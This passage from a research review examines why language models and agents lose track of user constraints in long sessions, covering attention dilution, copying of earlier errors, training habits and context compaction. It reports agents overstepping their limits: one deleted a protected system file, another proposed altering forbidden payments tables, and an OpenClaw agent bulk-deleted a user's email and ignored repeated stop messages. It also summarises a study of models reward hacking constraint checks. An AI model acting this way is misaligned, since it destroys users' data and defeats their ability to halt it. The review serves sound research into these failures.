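Which constraints a model keeps following also depends on whether it is writing one long reply or replying over many turns. In a single reply, the model has no earlier replies showing how it handled the constraint. An instruction about the ending applies at only one point, and if the model writes past that point, it can't go back. Over many turns, the same constraint applies to every reply, and the model's earlier replies stay in the context as examples of following or breaking it. The constraint also gets further away as messages and tool results accumulate, so even a short reply may begin 20,000 tokens after it.

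The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The least stable requirement in Gamage's experiment was the audit marker, which also had to come at the end of a reply. Bans on single words held up in both studies, and compliance with the ban on "however" never fell below 90 percent in the four models without added tools. The main disagreement is about bullet points, which Mittal never banned. Whether a constraint is a prohibition or a requirement therefore predicts failure rather poorly. Failure seems to depend more on when the model has to act on the constraint and how strongly it tends to do something else.

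### Rules that arrive during a conversation

In real use, people add and change constraints as they go. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real chats, such as avoiding pronouns. It tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and another model judged whether each reply met every constraint in force.

Average accuracy fell by 26 points between the first turn and the last when the user gave one constraint at the start, and by 38 points when the user gave three. When the user started with one and added two more later, it fell by 63 points, partly because the number of constraints rose from one to three. But even once all three applied, models did worse than when they had received all three at the start.

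This result does not fit well with the idea that older rules have less influence. Models followed three constraints less well when the user added some of them later than when the conversation began with all three, even though the added constraints were more recent. The researchers suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new ones. Three rules in separate messages may be harder to treat as a set than three rules in one list.

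Unlike adding a constraint, replacing the old one with a new one returned accuracy to about its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. Models could therefore still follow a constraint they had just received late in a long conversation. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the beginning.

Gemini, the best model, lost at most 12 points with a single constraint but 40 when constraints accumulated. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers dropped the oldest text, which could include the constraint. This may explain some of the losses in other models.

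### How many constraints a model can keep

Models can fail to follow constraints even in a short prompt if there are too many of them. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 required words (*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*). When 500 words were required, the best model included only 68 percent of them.

Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, re-ran this test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Current models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 to find the new limits. GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words in most runs of up to 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000.

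GPT-5.5 does far worse when the constraints are of different kinds. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models up to 12 constraints on a short text, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs and using no word longer than eight letters, and used programs to check the results. GPT-5.5 was the best model, but with seven constraints it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

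One reason for the contrast is the way of scoring. Arize counted the share of words included, so a score of 99 percent on 5,000 words leaves about 50 missing. Vasileva counted only replies that met every constraint. If a model keeps each constraint with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, it keeps all *k* of them with probability:

*q*ᵏ

If a model has a 90 percent chance of following each of seven constraints, independently of the others, it has only a 48 percent chance (0.9⁷) of following all seven. A model can therefore be good at each constraint and still break at least one in about half its responses.

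How well a model follows a constraint also depends on the kind of constraint. A model can work through a list of required words one at a time, and each word it has used stays used. A banned letter or an exact number of paragraphs constrains the whole text. In Vasileva's data, each added constraint reduced compliance with structural constraints about twice as much as compliance with vocabulary constraints. Of the three rules in the invoicing program, storing money as whole cents is most like a banned letter, because a single line can break it.

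Vasileva found that failures within each model were close to independent, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. In the results pooled across models, prompts with eight constraints had each one met 40.7 percent of the time. If failures in the pooled results were independent, models would meet all eight less than 0.1 percent of the time, but they did so 5.7 percent of the time. This is probably because the pooled average combines models of very different quality, and the good ones account for most of the complete successes.

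Near-independence implies that rearranging the constraints should not help much, and their order in the prompt made almost no difference in this experiment. Asking the model to plan first did not help, and letting it correct its answer or try five times raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

Order can matter in much longer lists. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) reviews the results of the 500-word test and notes that models missed later words noticeably more often than earlier ones when the list had 150 to 200 words. The difference was small with only a few words, and the misses were evenly spread again in the longest lists.

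Long lists of mixed rules almost guarantee a violation. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about words, lengths and paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply without a violation. Even a model that kept each rule 95 percent of the time would keep all 80 in fewer than 2 percent of replies, so a model can follow most of the rules and still fail this test. Layout made little difference with that many rules. Moving 160 rules from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth, so a team cannot assume the system prompt is the better place for a long list.

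### Constraints on code

Models also have more trouble following constraints in coding tasks as the number of constraints grows. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a maximum line length 99 and 97 percent of the time when it was the only style rule. With five other rules added, success fell to 20 and 2 percent. Both models are long out of date, but a single violation is still enough to break a line limit, as with a ban on bullet points.

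In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) studied constraints on the design of whole programs. Agents built the server side of web applications in 80 tasks and added features to existing ones in 20 more. The researchers specified the same outward behaviour throughout but varied how much they prescribed of the internal structure, such as the architecture, the database and the library for reading and writing it. The share of checks that capable agents passed was, on average, 30 percentage points lower when the researchers prescribed all of it than when they left the structure open.

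Agents did better with Flask, a web framework that imposes few conventions, than with Django or FastAPI. The leading causes of failure were data-handling errors, such as badly composed database queries. This suggests that the prescribed design was harder to build, which is different from an agent losing track of a constraint. An agent may use the required database library as instructed and still write a query that returns the wrong rows. The 30-point loss is therefore good evidence that constraints lower performance, but weak evidence about how often agents forget them.

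### Agents that browse, run commands and move objects

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to break a constraint, but also more chances to fail in other ways. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by adding steps that no agent could skip, or by joining several tasks together. Success rates usually held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few additions for web agents, and later for agents working with operating systems and databases.

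The researchers sorted failures into seven categories, and a run could belong to several. Agents missed changes in their environment, misread instructions, made false assumptions, planned badly, or carried an early mistake forward. The remaining two categories concern lost information. "Memory limitation" means that the text had dropped out of the context or that the agent had retrieved only part of it. "Catastrophic forgetting" means that the text was still there but the agent ignored it. (In machine learning, the second term usually refers to a model losing old skills when it trains on new ones.)

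Their examples of ignored constraints look much like the broken rules in coding sessions. A shopping agent filtered for new products, then after a long search added a refurbished one to the cart. An agent told not to modify sensitive system files later ran a script that deleted one. Another, told never to touch the payments tables in a database, proposed dropping an index on them during a cleanup.

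Ignored constraints, lost text and false assumptions together made up 27.5 percent of the failures, and four other categories made up the rest. The researchers name forgetting as one of the main obstacles to longer tasks, but bad planning was a larger problem. The model that assigned the categories agreed well with a human annotator on a sample of 40 failures, though two human annotators agreed less well with each other.

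The coding-session study by Tang and colleagues combined ignored text and missing text in one "context loss" category. Separating the two is an improvement, but it is still a judgment made from a log after the event.

### Restating the constraint

If a constraint is losing influence, the obvious remedy is to restate it. Gamage recommends restating it at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3, based on when compliance with the bullet-point rule fell below half. Gamage says in the paper's summary that this restores compliance, but reports no trial of it.

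When Mittal tested reminders, compliance rose to between 90 and 100 percent, but the prompts with reminders also differed in other ways. They put the constraint first, under a heading marked as important, and left out the original writing task, so the model had one task instead of two and wrote much shorter replies. In a fairer comparison, Mittal changed only the reminder, on prompts with one to five constraints. Average gains were between 1.7 and 5.8 points, and in some conditions the reminder reduced compliance. Each condition had only ten prompts, so these gains and losses may be due to chance.

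Restating seems to help more in conversations, where the constraints may be many messages back. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which users gave up to six formatting requirements over 20 turns. The share of requirements that models met rose by 22.3 percentage points when all of them were repeated at the end of the input. Repeating them also put scattered requirements in one place, which may have helped as much as making them recent.

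In Zhu and Yuan's study, a reminder at turn 12 raised success from 54 to 65.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 88 to 92 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4, already at 96 percent, gained 1.6 points. Gemini reached 78.4 percent with a fuller procedure that placed the constraint at the start of every turn, reworded it as a condition that was easy to check, and made the model retry up to twice if its answer failed the check. On average across models, restating the constraint every turn produced 62 percent of the procedure's gain and increased the number of tokens by about 13 percent.

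Automatic reminders can also make a model follow a rule that no longer applies. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 cases in which the user had cancelled or changed a constraint. Without a reminder, models followed the old version in one case. They followed it in 26 cases when the software kept repeating the old version, and in none when it repeated the updated version. In one conversation, the user had changed the required last word from END to DONE, but the model kept writing END when given the outdated reminder. Similarly, if the owner of the invoicing program told the agent that it may now delete test customers without asking, but the harness kept inserting "ask before deleting data" at every turn, the agent might keep asking.

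## Why instructions lose influence as the context grows

There are four main explanations for why a model stops following a constraint that is still in its context. The constraint may get a smaller share of the model's attention as other text accumulates, or it may sit in a part of the context that models use poorly. The model may also copy its own earlier violations, or a habit from training may outweigh the constraint. Several can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, shortening the context should help if the constraint is getting too little attention, but it does little about a habit from training.

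### A shrinking share of attention

Since attention weights add up to one, each new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a rule is *m* tokens long, and each of its tokens scores *a* points higher than each of the *N* other tokens. The rule's share of the attention is then:

share = *m*eᵃ / (*m*eᵃ + *N*)

In a toy example with invented numbers, each token of a 50-token rule has an attention score 4 points higher than any other token. Since e⁴ is about 54.6, the rule counts as much as 2,730 ordinary tokens. It gets about 58 percent of the attention among 2,000 other tokens, but under 3 percent among 100,000. If this dilution were the whole explanation, a rule would lose influence steadily as text was added, whatever the text was about.

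A model can make up for dilution by learning to give important text higher scores. In the toy example, a score advantage of 7.9 would bring the rule's share back to 58 percent among 100,000 tokens. The advantage only has to grow with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase. Scalable-Softmax, a proposed change to the formula, multiplies the scores by a factor that also grows with the logarithm of the length.

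Even small models seem to compensate for dilution when they only have to look something up. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among random words, random numbers or copies of one sentence, then asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96 percent of the time, even with 32,000 tokens of filler. Simple dilution does not easily explain this accuracy. The result also fits Gamage's padding control, in which neutral text caused fewer extra failures than descriptions of cloud tools.

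When Liu filled the same space with other sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Liu concludes that competition for attention, rather than length, causes the decline. However, the longest of these contexts contained about 50 other codes for the river on average, and nothing showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In shorter contexts where no sentence contradicted the right one, all five models answered correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time.

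*Unable to Forget* (2025) is a fairer test of competition because its question has a right answer, the latest of several values. Models often returned an earlier value instead. After 100 updates, telling them to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points, and the wrong answers clustered among the values given just before that instruction. An owner who has changed the discount rule several times in one session may have the same problem.

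Following a rule is probably harder than looking up a code. Liu's question includes the river's name, so it closely matches the sentence that holds the answer. When an agent writes a line of code for a discount, nothing in that line mentions whole cents, so the whole-cents rule may have a much smaller score advantage. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) similarly distinguishes a fact that answers a question from a rule that always applies.

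In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write samples of 2,048 tokens. Only 31 percent of the samples were entirely in French, but 94 percent were when Xiang raised the attention scores of the instruction. In a model three times the size, the same change raised the share from 84 percent to between 94 and 100 percent. However, it also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that talked about the instruction in their second half, from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent.

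This is good evidence that extra attention can make a model follow an instruction. It is weaker evidence that the instruction failed because its share of attention shrank, since extra attention might compensate for some other problem. In the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text to cancel the dilution. In a more natural test with eight-turn conversations, the share of conversations that stayed in French rose from 78 percent to at most 91 percent. With 32 conversations per condition, the increase could be due to chance.

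### Attention is not the same as influence

Xiang also measured how quickly a prompt's effect fades. Xiang gave small models two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and compared the models' internal numbers as that text went on. In trained models, the difference shrank by roughly three-quarters with every tenfold increase in the length of the text, in all but the first layers. It shrank at about the same rate whether the two prompts were unrelated or differed by a single word.

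A model's attention to the prompt was a poor indicator of this fading. One reason is that later tokens take in information from the prompt and pass it on, so a token can depend on a rule without giving much attention to the rule itself. Another is that models often give a large attention weight to the first token in the context, called an attention sink, and that weight has little to do with what the prompt contains.

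An instruction can also influence a model's output through the text the model has already written. If an instruction makes the first paragraph French, that paragraph makes the next one likely to be French, even if the instruction itself has almost no effect by then. When Xiang let two small models write freely, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text after 512 tokens, but not the prompt's details, wording or genre. A constraint that shows in every line of the output may therefore last longer than one that rarely comes up, such as asking before deleting data.

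### Position and length

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known work on position, tested how well models answered questions using several documents. They were most accurate when the relevant document was at the start or end of the context and less accurate when it was in the middle.

The U-shaped curve explains Robert C. Martin's complaint poorly. A rule at the start of a session stays at the start however long the session gets, so the curve predicts that it should be one of the rules the model is least likely to neglect. The curve better explains why a model might neglect a rule that the owner added halfway through.

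Later studies found other position effects. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested questions about images, accuracy was 45.2 percent when the relevant passage came first, 32.3 percent when it was in the middle and 28.6 percent when it came at the end. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews evidence that late text has the advantage in longer inputs. If so, an opening rule could lose its advantage as a session grows. The effect can also depend on small details of the prompt. In *Mixing Matters* (2026), changing the template cut a model's advantage for early text from 7.0 percentage points to 0.5 on a set of 200 questions.

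Most of this research is about finding facts, and position seems to matter less for instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of ten and whether models followed it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports that compliance ranged from 26 percent when an instruction was in a tool's description to 65 percent when it was repeated. But repeating an instruction changes more than its position, and the instruction's content explained four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did.

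*Lost in the Middle* (2025), a different paper with the same main title, found that disrupting attention to one item in a sequence impaired recall of that item and its neighbours, while disrupting attention to the first token impaired recall of the whole sequence. This suggests that the start of the context has a special role in recall, but not that models will follow a rule placed there.

Longer inputs can lower performance even when the model can retrieve the relevant text and its position is not the problem. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that they became less reliable on simple tasks as the input grew. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), five models could retrieve all the relevant information, but their performance on maths, question answering and code fell by 13.9 to 85 percent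 as the input grew. A similar drop occurred when the relevant text came immediately before the question, so distance between the two cannot explain it. Performance improved when the model recited the evidence before solving the problem.

This resembles the difference between recalling a rule and following it, since in both cases the model can reproduce the text but doesn't use it well. It is less clear that length itself causes the problem. The researchers also hid the extra tokens from the model's attention, leaving a gap in the position numbers where those tokens had been, and performance still fell. Liu got the same result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but argues that the gap causes the drop because models never encounter such gaps in training. In the test with secret codes, hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while the same filler didn't lower it when left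 visible.

Visible text can also lower performance, by an amount that depends on its content. In Liu's experiments, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score from 59.1 to 36.0 percent, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5 percent. Token count alone is therefore a rough guide to how much a long context will lower performance.

### Copying earlier output

A model's replies become part of the text it continues from. If one summary contains bullet points despite a rule against them, the model writes the next summary with both the rule and an example of breaking it in its context. This explanation predicts that failures depend on what the earlier replies contain, and that one mistake makes the next more likely.

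To show that an instruction loses influence as the context grows, we need to show that the chance of breaking it at each step goes up. Violations will accumulate even if that chance stays the same. For example, an agent that follows the whole-cents rule in 99 percent of its edits has an even chance of breaking it at least once by the 69th edit.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured this with a simple task. Models received a list matching common words to numbers. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this test, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers judged each addition against the model's previous total, so an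 earlier mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

To find out why models become less accurate over many turns, researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, most models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy from length over 100 turns, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

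Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were about as accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers in their history were wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that dropping old reasoning from the context reduced the influence of earlier turns. Removing older turns also helped models without reasoning, but this only works if the task doesn't depend on those turns. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

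A single planted error can also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep count while processing 400 records, and it never lost count in 20 runs. When Serval raised one of its earlier counts by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This is a little different from copying a bad habit, because the latest count was the obvious place to continue from. Reminding the model of the correct count before each later message fixed the problem within two steps every time.

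The content of a reminder matters, however. In another test, Serval repeated all the task's rules before each record. In all eight runs, the model made a mistake in recognising duplicate records within 25 steps, although such mistakes were rare without the repetition.

### Getting lost in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) created more realistic tasks by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several turns. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later says how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, performance was on average 39 percent lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

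Models did almost as well with a single message that listed all the pieces as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem. Performance also fell when the researchers split an instruction into just two pieces, so the drop did not require a long conversation. The models became much less consistent. Their best attempts at a task got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

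Laban and colleagues also tried restating the requirements. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent when it received all the requirements in one message and 59.1 percent when it received them one at a time. Repeating the earlier requirements on every turn raised the 59.1 percent score to 65.3 percent, and listing them all once more at the end raised it to 76.6 percent. Even with the full list in the latest message, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the list alone. Forgotten requirements can't explain this gap, so the most likely explanation is the rest of the conversation, which included the model's own earlier attempts. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too soon, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied on those answers.

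The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, which seems to conflict with the results from Sinha and colleagues. But the tasks differ. A model keeping a running total gets everything it needs on every turn, whereas a model given only part of a request may guess the rest, and the reasoning models' longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Li, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026). Splitting the instructions still lowered scores by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. To test the effect of the model's earlier replies, they replayed the same user messages but replaced each of those replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the average score across five models by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss.

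Removing the replies had a small effect on average but large effects on some kinds of task. It raised scores by 22.3 points on tasks that involved calling software functions, but lowered them by 13.3 points on coding, where an earlier draft can be useful. On tasks with a right or wrong result, it turned about half of the failures into successes and about 15 percent of the successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt, but in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies did much better than simply trying again.

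Shortening the context does not explain the gains. On a subset of 264 conversations, replacing each reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to match the reply's word count helped as much as replacing it with a single "Acknowledged". When the researchers removed one reply at a time, its distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference to whether removing it helped. How much Qwen3-14B attended to a reply also did not distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal made no difference.

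*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar decline on questions that require several facts, with or without a search tool. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, though this may be because follow-up questions are harder. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75 to 100 percent of the performance that models had lost when instructions came in pieces, so the loss is not an inevitable consequence of how these models work.

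### Habits and what training rewards

Some constraints go against what a model would do by default, such as a ban on bullet points for a model that favours them.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied the conflict between an instruction not to use a word and the model's tendency to produce it. It tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that each had a single expected word as their answer. The instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability when the model obeyed, but lowered it much less, or not at all, when the model failed.

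These failures happened in short prompts, so a habit can override a constraint even without a long context. Habits explain well which rules fail, but not why they fail more often later. A model's tendency to use bullet points is presumably as strong at turn 5 as at turn 25. For violations to increase, either the rule's influence has to weaken or the first few violations have to make later ones more likely. Xiang's free-writing test suggests how a default can take over. Between 4 and 11 of every 32 texts from Qwen2.5-0.5B changed language partway through, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language.

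Training may also affect which constraints models keep. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training favours finished tasks because programs can score them easily. This is plausible for a rule such as asking before deleting data, but less convincing for rules about format. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) trained models on many such constraints, each with a function that checked whether the reply complied. But *VerIF* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for instruction following as underexplored, so the lack of such training may have mattered more than difficulty in scoring.

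Rewarding constraints alone causes the opposite problem. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared publicly released models before and after training that rewarded them for meeting constraints. The models met more constraints afterwards, but their answers were worse. Adding a reward for answer quality largely prevented this. How models balance doing the task with meeting its constraints therefore depends partly on what training rewards. But Yoon and colleagues did not test whether rewarding only finished tasks makes models neglect constraints, and none of these three training studies measured how long models keep following a constraint in a long session.

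### How well established each cause is

The evidence is strongest for the influence of earlier output. Sinha, Serval, Li and their colleagues changed a model's previous replies while keeping the user's messages the same, and later performance changed. They tested sums, counts and tasks spread over several messages, but they didn't plant a violation of a standing rule, such as one stray bullet point, to see whether more followed. Models that copy wrong sums probably copy broken rules too, but this is an inference.

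It is also well established that performance often falls as the context grows, but this does little to explain the problem. Attention is a plausible mechanism, and Xiang's boost shows that attention can affect whether small models follow an instruction. No comparable experiment in this report tested a frontier model, and small models succeeded with 32,000 tokens of neutral text, which is evidence against dilution as a complete explanation. Position also affects performance, but too inconsistently to explain why opening rules in particular would lose influence.

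Good evidence supports the claim that habits compete with constraints. The data are consistent with the claim that training favours finished tasks, but do not establish it. Whatever the causes, they do not affect all models equally, since Gemma 4 31B complied almost perfectly over 25 turns.

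## Constraints deleted when the context is summarised

The four explanations in the previous section all assume that the constraint is still in the context. In a long session, the harness may have deleted it. The model then can't attend to the constraint, so remedies for weak influence, such as raising the rule's attention scores, have no effect. The agent may still happen to comply, but it can't use the rule to guide its work until somebody puts the text back.

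### How compaction works

In most coding agents, the harness compares the length of the session with a threshold somewhat below the context window before each call to the model (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). The threshold is usually 90 to 95 percent of the window (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). The default is 90 percent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, and UK AISI's *Compaction* describes an optional warning that tells the model to save important content to memory before compaction.

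When the session crosses the threshold, the harness sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, to be summarised. Salle and colleagues prompted the model to state what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next and which technical decisions it made. They also prompted it to include "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

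The harness then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses, including the one that OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes, also keep the most recent messages intact. The model no longer receives anything else, including older messages, command output and the contents of files it has read. Before summarising, some harnesses try measures that take less compute. Claude Code, for example, first shortens large tool outputs.

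The full transcript usually stays on disk, but making a fresh summary from it before every reply would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Each later compaction therefore works from the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a rule, later summaries will omit it too, unless the user repeats the rule or the agent comes across it again.

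Suppose the invoicing agent's summary records that it has added the discount column, the rounding tests pass and the next job is to tidy the customer table. If the summary leaves out "ask before deleting data", the agent will start tidying the table without that rule, even if everything in the summary is accurate.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost part of her inbox in a similar way. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about it. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction". The test inbox was too small to fill the context, so it could not have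 exposed this problem.

The agent began deleting email in bulk. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so Yue rushed to the computer to stop it. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated database entry, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

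This diagnosis is Yue's own. It is plausible, but her post does not include the summary, which would be the best evidence for it. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it, which seems to contradict her account. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes Yue asking what had happened, given her orders not to act without approval. If her question mentioned those orders, the agent could have learned of them from the question.

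A deleted rule also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which were new. The model may not have received them in time. OpenClaw's documentation lists several settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working. With one, the model sees the message once the tools already running have finished. With another, the message waits until the whole run ends, and with another, it aborts the run. We don't know which setting Yue used. Commenters cited by Tom's Hardware said that OpenClaw has a built-in command that is just the word "stop", but all of Yue's messages were longer.

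In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Yue's diagnosis by re-creating the task with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails, and the user told it to suggest deletions but not carry them out. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

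The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those, or 37 percent. It deleted emails in only 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. The sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five versions of the message telling the agent to continue. The agent received that message only after compaction, and the message may also have encouraged it to act.

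When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the rule puts it back in the context but doesn't correct the summary's description of the task.

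### What a short summary has to lose

Tirmazi and colleagues compare compaction to one person sending another a single message. The sender knows the whole session but not what the receiver will later need to know, and the receiver has to answer a question using only the message. The researchers prove that, for a given set of questions and error rate, the smallest possible summary is the same size as the smallest possible message. Existing results about messages therefore apply to summaries, and a minimum length proved this way holds however capable the model is.

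A simple counting argument shows why a summary can lose constraints. Suppose that any combination of 20,000 customers may be exempt from a discount, which gives 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of exempt customers. A summary of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, has only 16,000 bits, so there are at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible summaries. Some different lists must therefore produce the same summary. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell those lists apart, so for at least one of them it will be wrong about whether some customer is exempt.

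A summary can be shorter if it may sometimes be wrong. To record which *N* items are in a set, without ever missing one and with a chance of at most *ε* of wrongly including any other item, a summary needs at least this many bits in the worst case:

*N* log₂(1/*ε*)

For 15,000 items and a 1 percent error rate, that is about 100,000 bits, or 12,500 characters.

The researchers tested Anthropic's compaction service on a problem of this kind. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and told it that, after compaction, it would only have to say whether particular addresses were on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, less than one bit per address, and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. With these summaries, the model answered 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent of the questions wrongly in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in its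 context, it was wrong on only 2 percent. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, would have been wrong on about a third of the questions at the same size as the summaries.

This explains why compaction must lose some details, but not why it loses rules. The three rules for the invoicing program take up about 25 tokens, so even a short summary has room for them. When a summary leaves them out, the model has misjudged what the agent will need. This is an easy mistake because a rule about deleting data can look irrelevant after hours of work on discounts. Salle and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the model keeps what it needs to continue the task and drops the constraints because it needs them only to continue correctly.

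### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version of the paper) to measure how often compaction loses constraints. They wrote 15 constraints and placed each one in 150 long contexts: 50 chats, 50 tool-using sessions and 50 web research sessions. Another model then checked whether each constraint was still in the summary. On average, only 17 percent survived.

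That average combines very different results. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent of the constraints, depending on the setting. A method that kept only the five most recent turns lost nearly all the constraints, because they were in the first message. Longer contexts also made losses more likely. In tool-using sessions, about 90 percent of constraints survived at 10,000 tokens but far fewer did at 100,000, although the summaries were about the same length.

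In the tool-using sessions, when the user introduced a constraint as important, its survival rate rose from 9.1 to 22.0 percent with one combination of model and prompt, and from 24.4 to 38.3 percent with another. Constraints also tended to survive more often when they came late in the session, closer to the instruction to summarise.

The artificial contexts probably exaggerate the problem. The researchers built each chat context by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a rule from the first conversation could reasonably seem out of date by the end. They therefore also tested 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, using the coding sessions in which agents had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of these constraints.

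Salle and colleagues found that a much larger share of constraints survived compaction in ordinary use. They took 44 sessions with at least one compaction from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions that was also the source of the reports Yang and colleagues studied. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and judged that 81 percent were still in the next summary. With a second model, from another company, the figure was 75.5 percent.

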